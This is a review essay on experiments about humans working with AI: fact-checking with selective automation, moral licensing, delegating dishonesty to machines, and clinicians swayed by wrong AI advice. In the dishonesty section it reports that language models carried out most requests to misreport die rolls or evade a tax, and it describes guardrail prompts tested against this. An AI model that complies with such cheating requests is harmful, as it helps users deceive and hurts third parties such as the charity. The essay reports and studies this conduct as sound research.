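Collins is also unsure what the experiment varied. Besides the accuracy figure, Dell'Acqua changed several phrases in the description of the AI. Recruiters were told that the stronger AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that some of these words had an effect and the numbers had none. If so, a firm could buy the better AI and describe it more modestly. The recruiters can't have learned much about the difference from practice, since over 8 résumés the weaker AI would be right about 6 times and the stronger one about 7. Collins proposes repeating the experiment with different combinations of words.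 He expects the difference in the recruiters' accuracy to disappear, but thinks the difference in the time they spent is more likely to remain.

Replicating the result would not settle whether to give an AI rules or discretion, because both AIs gave advice on the same terms and the recruiters always made the decision. The experiment varied only the quality of the advice and how Dell'Acqua described it.

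### Finding out which cases people should decide

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky take up Collins's question of when people should be involved at all. They study fact-checkers who classify statements as true or false. An AI estimates the probability $x$ that each statement is true. The estimates are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% are true. An AI acting alone chooses the likelier answer, so it is right with probability $\max\{x, 1-x\}$.

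Let $V(x)$ be the probability that a person who has seen the estimate $x$ classifies the statement correctly. The best accuracy available on that statement is then

$$W(x) = \max\{V(x),\ x,\ 1-x\}.$$

If $V(x)$ is larger than both $x$ and $1-x$, a person should decide, and otherwise the AI should. A person who weighed all the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy it. So wherever $V(x)$ falls below $\max\{x, 1-x\}$, people are misusing information they have.

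The shape of $V$ also determines whether the designer should hide anything from the fact-checkers. Suppose that half of the statements have an estimate of 50% and half have 90%. The designer could show these figures or show 70% for every statement. Showing the real figures is better if the average of $V(0.5)$ and $V(0.9)$ is higher than $V(0.7)$, which is true if $V$ is convex, or curves upwards. If people stopped working whenever they saw a confident estimate, $V$ could lose this shape and a vaguer AI could produce better results, as can happen in Athey and colleagues' effort model.

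All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on $x$, not on how the designer words it or which estimates lie behind it. If that holds, a single experiment measuring $V$ is enough to predict how any such division of work will perform.

#### The two stages

In the first stage, held in July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw estimates from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accuracy also improved their chances of winning $20.

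Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. They did better than the AI when it was completely uncertain, getting 62% of cases right where the AI alone would have gotten 50%, but worse when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. $V$ was close to convex, so there was no reason to hide the estimates.

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested the policies two months later on 2,000 new people. Everyone judged eight statements under each policy. For policies that let the AI decide some cases, the accuracy and time below are averages over all statements.

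| Policy | Who decides when the AI is confident | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure with automation | AI | The AI's estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| No disclosure with automation | AI | The average estimate for all the cases left to them | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Full disclosure, no automation | Person | The AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
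| Stoplight | Person | One of three estimates: low, middling or high | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| No disclosure, no automation | Person | The share of all statements that are true | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Selective automation, the arrangement in the first two rows, performed best. It was more accurate than letting people decide everything with the AI's help and took less than half as much of their time. It also beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. Showing people the AI's estimates for the cases left to them made no detectable difference, since the estimates contained little useful information in those cases.

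The predictions were good, but people without help did better than expected, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people. This contradicts the assumption behind $V$, but the error was under two points and did not change which policies did best.

In this experiment, the AI judges each statement, but fixed cut-offs that the designer sets in advance determine when its judgment is final. The experiment did not include a rule that classifies the statements without AI. The simplest such rule, calling every statement true, would be right 65.4% of the time, not far below people's unaided accuracy.

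#### Better than the person, or better than both

People who saw the AI's estimates and made every decision scored 72.3%, better than people alone (68.9%) but worse than the AI alone (73.3%). Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average in their 2024 meta-analysis, and again in 2026 for generative AI.

If the law requires a person to make each decision, it is useful to know that the AI improves on the person alone. An organisation that is free to choose needs to know whether the combination beats both the person alone and the AI alone. These fact-checkers did worse with the AI than the AI did alone. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the stronger AI also did slightly better than recruiters alone, but about 11 points worse than the AI alone.

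Even the harder test compares the combination with a single decision-maker who handles every case. Selective automation can beat that benchmark because the AI is better at some cases and people at others, but only if someone can tell beforehand which are which.

### Overconfidence did more damage than lost effort

People put in somewhat less effort when they saw the AI's estimates. They spent 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48, and consulted outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%. They cut back most where the AI was confident, spending 7 seconds less on each statement to which it gave more than a 75% chance of being true.

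Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this lowered the accuracy of the information people found for themselves by only 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated very likely to be false. The loss may be so small because, unlike the manager in Athey and colleagues' model, the fact-checkers saw the AI's confidence rating before choosing how hard to work, so they could save their effort for the statements where it was most useful.

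People's overconfidence in their own answers was a bigger problem. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they marked as certainly true, 16% were false. They remained overconfident even though the screen showed them the right answer after every statement.

Someone who overrules a confident AI may be giving too much weight to their own information or too little to the AI's. To distinguish these errors, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much people know on their own from the answers of those who saw no AI estimates. They then calculated how a perfect reasoner would combine that knowledge with the AI's estimates, and compared this with what people did. Perfect reasoning would raise accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting only people's overconfidence in their own information would raise it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their neglect of the AI's estimates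 would raise it by 0.1.

This analysis was not planned in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way. It may not apply to experts, since an earlier experiment found that radiologists neglected the AI but were not overconfident. For amateurs, it suggests that explaining how good the AI is would achieve little, because they already gave its estimates about the right weight and needed to give less to their own.

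### What a stronger AI would change

GPT-4o is now an old model. Because $V$ describes people, not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the effect of a better model without running another experiment. They gave 5,000 of the statements to GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, and let it search the web.

| | GPT-4o, no web access | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
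| People decide everything and see the AI's estimates | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

In this sample, giving people the final say on every case produced slightly better results than GPT-4o alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the result would be 3.4 points lower than with the AI alone. The joint result still rises when the AI improves, whereas the formal models predict a dip, but people's decisions would cancel a growing part of the improvement. Selective automation would avoid that loss and still leave about one case in seven to people. However, it would gain less than half a point over the AI alone, because the person and the AI are about equally good in most of those cases.

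Even that small gain may be an overestimate. In the 2024 experiment, people could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so they often had information that it lacked. GPT-5.6 Sol can look up the same pages, which leaves people with less to add when it is uncertain. The model's own score is probably too low. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of its supposed errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

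## Experiments on moral licensing and dishonesty through machines

The recruiters and fact-checkers earned more when they were right, so they had no reason to want a wrong answer. In many jobs, though, people gain from wrong answers, such as inflated expense claims, and a system might affect how tempted they are to give them. According to the licensing hypothesis, people feel excused from acting ethically when a system appears to handle the ethics for them. If so, a system with a reputation for good judgment could do more harm than a crude rule that nobody trusts to get the ethics right.

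The hypothesis assumes that a good deed makes people behave worse afterwards, and that a machine's good conduct counts as a good deed by the person using it. Psychologists have been testing the first assumption for 25 years.

### Whether good deeds license bad ones

In the original 2001 experiments on moral licensing, people who had rejected openly prejudiced statements were then more likely to discriminate in an imaginary hiring decision. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effect was large in those experiments, at 0.87 standard deviations, but only 0.15 in a replication across many laboratories.

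*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the average effect at 0.31. It also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had favoured positive results. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) applied two statistical corrections for this, one of which reduced the effect to −0.05 and the other to 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspect that the first estimate may be too low and the second too high.

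Ferguson and colleagues point out another bias in the early meta-analyses, which included only studies where researchers had predicted licensing and left out similar experiments in which one good deed led to another. In their wider set of 217 results, licensing was reliable only when researchers measured a bad act, such as cheating, and not when they measured a reduction in good acts, such as smaller donations. The effect on bad acts was modest, with an effect size of 0.25.

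Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, avoided the problem of selective publication by drawing studies at random and repeating them online, with samples two and a half times as large. About three-quarters of the original findings had shown licensing. Of the 25 findings in the replications, 18 showed no effect, 5 showed people behaving consistently well, and 2 showed licensing, one of them marginally. Those two concerned dishonesty and other immoral acts, as Ferguson and colleagues' results would predict, but they are weak evidence for a general theory.

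The most recent meta-analysis may reconcile these results. Rotella and colleagues divided 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants, by whether anyone was observing the participants. After correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was 0.51 with an observer and −0.01 without one. With an observer, the data were about nine times as likely if licensing exists as if it doesn't. Without one, they were about nine times as likely if it doesn't exist. This would explain why so many online replications failed, since people usually take part in them alone. But the observed and unobserved experiments may also have differed in other ways.

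If licensing does need an audience, someone using a well-behaved system alone should be at little risk of it, while an executive who has told the press about the company's ethical AI might be at greater risk.

### The missing test with AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a system that seems to handle the ethics makes its users less ethical. A good test would randomly assign people to use a system with a visible ethics check or the same system without one, then measure their honesty on a later task that doesn't involve the system, with and without an observer.

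The closest test concerns energy use. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 173 people in Britain chose between a chatbot with a high performance rating and one with a lower performance rating but a better energy label. Both were secretly the same model. If choosing the greener chatbot had licensed people to waste energy, the 68 who chose it should have used it more than the other 105 used theirs. Both groups used their chatbots about as much. Those who chose the greener one sent a median of 4.5 prompts and the others sent 4, and the prompts were of similar length.

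This is weak evidence against licensing. With groups of that size, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, which is larger than even the early estimate of 0.31. People also chose their own chatbot, so those who picked the greener one may have been thriftier to begin with, which would hide any licensing. Using a few extra prompts is also very different from lying.

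*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes another way moral AI could make a population less moral. In its model, people choose AI agents to deal with other people on their behalf. The agents change which human preferences are advantageous, and therefore which become more common over time. This decline would not be moral licensing, because nobody in the model feels excused by having a moral agent.

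### Giving a machine rules, examples or a goal

Köbis and colleagues came closest to comparing rules with discretion. They used the die-roll task, a standard measure of dishonesty. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

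In the first experiment, 597 people in the United States either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways.

| Who reports | What the person decides | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Each report | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Which of three datasets to use: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
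| A machine pursuing a goal | Where to set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. Among those who did, the results were almost the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer, but about half delegated whichever method was on offer. People did not seem to seek out vagueness, even though they took advantage of it when they had it.

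Even the rules lowered honesty by 20 percentage points, which the researchers had not expected. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has stated the lie explicitly, yet more people did this than lied in their own reports. Delegation itself therefore seems to reduce honesty. Replacing the goal with explicit rules would recover 60 of the 80 points lost, but recovering the other 20 would require people to do the reporting themselves.

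The 15% figure is close to the 14% that random choice would produce, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But random choice would also have spread people evenly over the six dishonest settings. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, at least a third of those who cheated did so to the fullest, about twice the share expected from random choice. Changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" made little difference.

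The experiment varied how much the person had to spell out, while the machine had almost no discretion throughout. Under the goal method, a simple program altered randomly chosen rolls until their total matched the setting on the dial. The experiment shows how being able to give a vague instruction can tempt people to be dishonest. A system with real judgment might refuse the instruction or carry it out more cleverly.

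### Deniability without a good deed

Plausible deniability explains these results better than licensing does, because the participants' dishonesty depended on how openly they had to ask for the lie. Licensing requires a good deed first, and the participants had not done one. The machine also had no ethical reputation for them to rely on.

The participants almost certainly knew what they were asking for. A separate group of people mostly predicted correctly what a machine would do after training on each dataset, and "maximize profit" clearly implies lying when the only way to earn more is to misreport. The dial seems to let people request a lie without putting it into words, and so avoid seeing themselves as liars. Köbis and colleagues infer this from the pattern of cheating. They also asked participants about guilt, responsibility and fear of punishment, but the answers showed no clear pattern.

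The two explanations, licensing and deniability, call for different remedies. If licensing were the problem, a firm could stop advertising its system's ethical credentials. To reduce deniability, the firm would have to make people state what they want, or show them what the system is about to report and ask them to approve it. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim ignorance and always offering the option not to delegate. They did not test an approval step, which might become a formality.

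### Asking a language model to cheat

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language. In a third set of experiments, 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, one for a language model and one for another person. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share with explicit rules and far below the 85% with the dial. There was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

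This limits what we can conclude from the dial about discretion in general. A written request can leave much to the agent's judgment, yet written requests produced no more dishonesty than a table of rules. Perhaps having to write a request makes people face what they are asking for. A firm that gives staff a "prioritise revenue" slider may therefore risk more dishonesty than one that makes them write out their instructions.

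The bigger difference was in how the agents responded. When the instructions called for full cheating, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports. The humans complied less often even though they earned a bonus for each report that matched what the instructor wanted. About 14 in every 100 instructions written for machines asked for full cheating. At those rates, human agents would carry out about 6 of the 14 and GPT-4 about 13, so full cheating would roughly double even if people's requests were no more dishonest.

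Köbis and colleagues found a similar gap in a more realistic task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out 26% of the requests for full evasion, and GPT-4 carried out 61%. People also intended machine agents to declare slightly less of their income than human agents (82.9% against 85.0%). Both kinds of agent were free to interpret their instructions, so these comparisons show what is lost when a machine replaces a person who might refuse, but not whether a fixed rule would do better.

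In another experiment, people chose agents based on the agents' past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Staff who pick their own AI tools could likewise choose dishonest ones, even if their organisation controls how they write instructions.

#### Guardrails and the age of the models

Without safeguards, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of requests for full cheating on the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. Köbis and colleagues tested three messages as safeguards. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the second was a statement that misreporting the die was dishonest, and the third was a prohibition: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They placed each message either in the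 system prompt, where a firm would put its standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request.

GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the six combinations. The other three models, all newer, mostly kept cheating unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's request. In the tax task, the milder messages also worked well there, except on Llama.

A dishonest user would not add a message forbidding a specific kind of cheating, although a firm's software could add one automatically. It is harder to foresee each kind of cheating and write a prohibition for it. Still, a narrow rule worked better than an appeal to principle, so a firm that gives a system discretion may need fixed rules for what the system must never do.

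The models tested are now old, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to the systems people use in late 2026. The GPT-4 version in the guardrail tests dates from June 2023, and the researchers ran those tests on the die-roll task in December 2024 and January 2025. Newer models are not necessarily safer in this respect, since GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and the easiest to correct. The results on rules, examples and goals are less dated because they concern human behaviour and did not involve a language model.

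### Handing over a moral choice

People may also delegate to avoid responsibility when they have nothing to gain by lying. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked more than 5,600 people to choose between two real charities. One donation would buy a mosquito net for one child, and the other would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants could decide themselves or delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant. Their pay didn't depend on the choice.

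In the larger of two studies, with samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 18.3% when it was a person. This is surprising because people generally tell researchers they don't want machines making moral decisions. Making the donation real instead of hypothetical raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7%, but lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%.

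Hüholt and Szech think that people talk themselves into trusting the AI because this lets them avoid a burden. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its moral ability at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so the higher stakes probably caused this small difference. Those who delegated also felt less responsible, especially if they had chosen the AI, but this may be because people who care less about a decision are more willing to delegate it.

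The reasons people gave in the first study suggest a different explanation. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% wrote that it would decide better and 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% the second. People who chose the AI may have been hiding their real motive, even from themselves, or they may have sincerely thought that a computer would be good at comparing charities. Neither study included a fixed rule, such as always helping the larger number of children, which could have shown whether people wanted judgment or just wanted someone else to decide.

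Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, connect responsibility more directly with selfishness. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger, and could take extra time to involve ChatGPT in the decision. About 35% did so, and they gave the stranger less. People with generous dispositions were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so the smaller gifts were not simply the result of selfish people choosing it. But because participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, those who did may have already decided to keep more of the money and wanted an excuse.

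Delegating to a machine can also change how other people judge the person who delegates. Hüholt and Szech cite one experiment in which observers punished a bad outcome less if the decision-maker had delegated to a machine, and another in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a human. Outside the laboratory, a judge can use a machine's recommendation to deflect blame for a decision, while people may blame the nearest human for an accident involving a machine.

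### Dishonest advice

An AI system can also encourage dishonesty when a person still makes the decision. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) gave people written advice before they rolled a die in private and reported the result. The advice encouraged either honesty or lying, and came from either another person or GPT-J, a small language model that the researchers had trained on human advice. Since nobody else saw the die, the researchers measured lying by how far the average report exceeded 3.5, the average roll of a fair die.

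The 1,817 participants reported an average of 3.98 when they received no advice. Dishonest advice from the AI raised the average to 4.59, more than doubling the excess over 3.5, and dishonest advice from a person raised it to 4.58. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made no difference, which is discouraging for laws that rely on disclosure. Participants also rated responsibility for their report on a scale from 0 (all mine) to 100 (all the adviser's). The average rating was 28 when they knew the adviser was an AI and 27 when they knew it was a person.

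Bad advice made people more dishonest, but it made no difference whether the advice came from a machine or a human. The experiment compared machine advice with human advice and no advice, and participants always made the report themselves, so it isn't evidence about how much discretion to give a machine.

However, one of its null results is relevant to licensing. People who received AI advice to be honest gave an average report of 4.00, almost exactly the same as people who received no advice. The advice didn't make people more honest, but it didn't make them feel free to lie either. This is only indirect evidence, because reading advice is not a good deed and the AI took no responsibility for the outcome.

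### Small stakes and online samples

Participants in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll task could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. Leib and colleagues offered up to £3, but paid only one participant in ten. Both studies recruited participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, and the participants risked neither their jobs nor prosecution. Some may have seen the dial as part of a game, or thought that researchers who provided a setting called "maximize profit" were giving them permission to use it.

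There are still reasons to take the results seriously. Earlier research cited by Köbis and colleagues found that cheating on die rolls predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling. In their tax task, evasion hurt a charity that participants cared about, and machines still carried out most requests for full evasion. But that task used only written instructions, so nobody has shown that the large gap in cheating between specifying rules and setting a goal persists when a charity bears the cost.

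That gap may also be larger because the control group was unusually honest. Participants saw their rolls on a screen, so they could suspect that the researchers knew the truth, and people tend to lie less in that version of the task than with a physical die. With more privacy, more of them might have lied in their own reports, leaving less room for a machine to increase dishonesty. At work, using a machine may give people more privacy because they don't have to ask a colleague to lie, or less because its logs may record the request.

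Köbis and colleagues also point to real cases. In one, the US Justice Department sued the maker of rent-setting software over price-fixing. The software had been marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The case fits their account of how a vague goal can lead to misconduct that nobody specified. But there is no comparison group of landlords who had to write their own pricing rules, and some landlords might have written rules that did the same thing.

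## Trials in which clinicians receive right and wrong advice

Medical trials can show how advice affects people who know the subject well and are trying to be accurate. Doctors want the right diagnosis, whereas people in the dishonesty experiments gained from wrong answers.

In most of these trials, researchers collect archived scans or short written cases (vignettes) for which experts have already settled the answer. They show clinicians each case with a suggestion beside it, and deliberately make some of the suggestions wrong. Planting errors saves a lot of time. If a system errs once in 50 cases, a clinician who reads 50 cases will see about one mistake, which is too few to study. But clinicians in these trials then see mistakes much more often than they would when using a good system in practice.

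Comparing right advice with wrong advice measures how much the advice sways clinicians. Comparing wrong advice with no advice measures the harm one mistake does. Comparing the whole mixture of right and wrong advice with no advice measures the tool's overall effect, which a hospital needs to know before buying it. Some of the most alarming results come from trials that made only the first comparison, which cannot show that a tool is worse than no tool. All of the trials leave the decision to the clinician and none includes a fixed rule, so they test how well people supervise a fallible adviser, which is only part of the question about discretion.

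### Radiologists with a misleading adviser

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw each image beside a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

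| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Average over the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

The last column is a weighted average of the other two. Nobody read the images without suggestions, so this average has no baseline. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 62% of the images correctly on their own, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by 18 points, the wrong ones lowered it by 42, and the two effects cancelled out. If they would have graded only 50% correctly, the suggestions raised their overall accuracy by 12 points, even though the system giving them was badly flawed.

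In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the alarm. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

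The aneurysm study found no effect on the most experienced readers, but in the mammography study even the most experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. One possible reason is that neighbouring BI-RADS grades are easy to confuse, so a wrong suggestion can change which one a reader chooses. Some of the 12 mammograms may also have been so hard to grade that experts would have got them wrong anyway. The aneurysm groups were tiny, and a modest effect could easily be missed in 30 readings.

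### Doctors who had trained for it

Training doctors to evaluate AI output critically is the obvious way to keep them from following wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in Pakistan, between June and August 2025, of 44 physicians who had already completed a 20-hour course that included such training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who did not know which group a doctor was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

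Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the leading diagnosis alone was 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the whole loss came from those three, each flawed recommendation lowered the average score on its case by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the drop among doctors who consulted it was about 40 points per flawed recommendation.

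That is a large effect among doctors who had learned to look for mistakes. But the control group received good AI advice, so the trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice. It does not show whether the doctors would have done better with no AI. It also does not show that the course failed, because all the doctors had taken it and bad advice might have harmed the performance of untrained doctors even more.

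Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians four real children's records each, two with a tool that highlights possible signs of autism and suggests a diagnosis, and two without it. The clinicians made 28 correct decisions out of 42 (66.7%) without the tool and 24 out of 42 (57.1%) with it. Chance could easily produce this difference, although it is in the direction that worries critics of such tools.

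The study's most striking figure, that trainees were right 0% of the time when the tool was wrong, is even weaker evidence, because the reported percentages fit together only if that figure describes four decisions. Fully trained clinicians were right more often when the tool was wrong (67%) than when it was right (56%), which probably reflects chance or the choice of cases. The result on confidence is more useful. Clinicians were equally confident whether the tool was right or wrong, so a colleague could not have used their confidence to spot the bad decisions.

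### Trials in which the advice helped

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), any wrong advice was the AI's own error, not one planted by the researchers. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of these, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

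The researchers also ran the assistant in the background when doctors could not see it, which let them measure how often doctors made the same mistakes without its advice. Most trials miss this. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis, compared with 38.8% of those who had not seen it. About two-thirds of the apparent automation bias therefore came from cases that were hard for both doctors and the software. The remaining 17 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.09), though a real effect of that size would matter.

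*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast-imaging trainees, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. That count includes mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI, so it can overstate how often the AI misled them.

The Spanish trial may somewhat overstate the assistant's benefit. The doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, as they normally would, and the researchers chose difficult cases that left plenty of room for improvement. At least one of the researchers also works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Still, the 12-point gain already includes the harm from the assistant's real mistakes, and a trial with planted errors cannot measure that net effect.

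Gains can be much bigger among beginners. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, 77.5% of leading diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of students with the model were right and none without it were, so students had little to lose by accepting its suggestion.

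Results for qualified doctors are mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared physicians reading radiology cases with and without advice. Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with ordinary advice and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses, but neither difference was statistically significant. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. He finds stronger evidence of benefit in narrow detection tasks, including live screening, and considers the evidence of harm suggestive but in need of better studies.

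### How often the advice would have to be wrong

Whether an adviser does more harm than good depends partly on how often it errs. Let $R$ be the clinicians' average score when the advice is right, $W$ their score when it is wrong, $U$ their score with no advice, and $e$ the share of cases in which the advice is wrong. The advice does net harm when

$$(1-e)R + eW < U, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e > \frac{R-U}{R-W}.$$

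The trial in Pakistan provides two of these numbers. $R$ is 84.9, and if each flawed recommendation took away 28 points, $W$ is about 57. Nobody measured $U$ for these doctors and cases, so the break-even rate has to be calculated for a range of values of $U$.

| Score the doctors would get without AI | Share of wrong advice at which harm equals benefit |
|---|---|
| 60% | 89% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 75% | 35% |
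| 80% | 18% |

In the Pakistan trial, half of the AI's recommendations were wrong. At that error rate, the AI lowered the doctors' scores only if they would have scored more than about 71% without it. In the trial that Sánchez reviews, the doctors without GPT-4 scored 74%. They were different doctors with different cases, but if the doctors in Pakistan would also have scored 74% unaided, AI advice would lower their scores only if more than 39% of it were wrong. That is far more errors than anyone should accept from a diagnostic tool, which suggests that tools with ordinary error rates would usually help on this measure.

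The sum counts every point equally, but some medical mistakes are more serious than others. With $U$ at 75%, right advice gains about 10 points per case and wrong advice loses about 18. If the mistakes that wrong advice causes were five times as serious as those that right advice prevents, the break-even rate would fall from 35% to 10%. An adviser could therefore improve doctors' average score and still do net harm if it occasionally talked them out of diagnosing an obvious heart attack.

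$W$ also probably changes with the error rate. Doctors will soon stop listening to an adviser that is wrong a third of the time, but they may follow one that has been right for months into a mistake that someone new to the tool would catch. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* and concluded that clinicians can perform worse with AI than without it when the AI errs often enough and they trust it highly. Frequent errors tend to destroy trust over time, so the two conditions are most likely to coincide when a tool is new or when clinicians seldom find out whether it was right.

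### Advice that is uncertain rather than wrong

Advice can do harm even when it contains no clear mistake. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers also ran the fact-checking experiment. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from past patients and estimated the probability of each abnormality. Random assignment determined whether they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare the same radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI.

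The standard of correctness was the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did bring their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' averaged opinion.

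Average accuracy stayed flat, but the effect varied with the AI's prediction. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but when its prediction was uncertain, they did worse than they had without it. Like the fact-checkers, the radiologists must have been misusing information they had.

#### Two errors in reasoning

Agarwal and colleagues describe how the radiologists changed their minds with an equation in log-odds, where the odds are $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$:

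$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = b \times (\text{evidence from the AI}) + d \times \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}.$$

A perfect reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. The researchers estimated $b$ at 0.26 and $d$ at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. The paper calls this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists also made the double-counting error that Amin and colleagues modelled, treating the AI's reading of the same X-ray as independent evidence.

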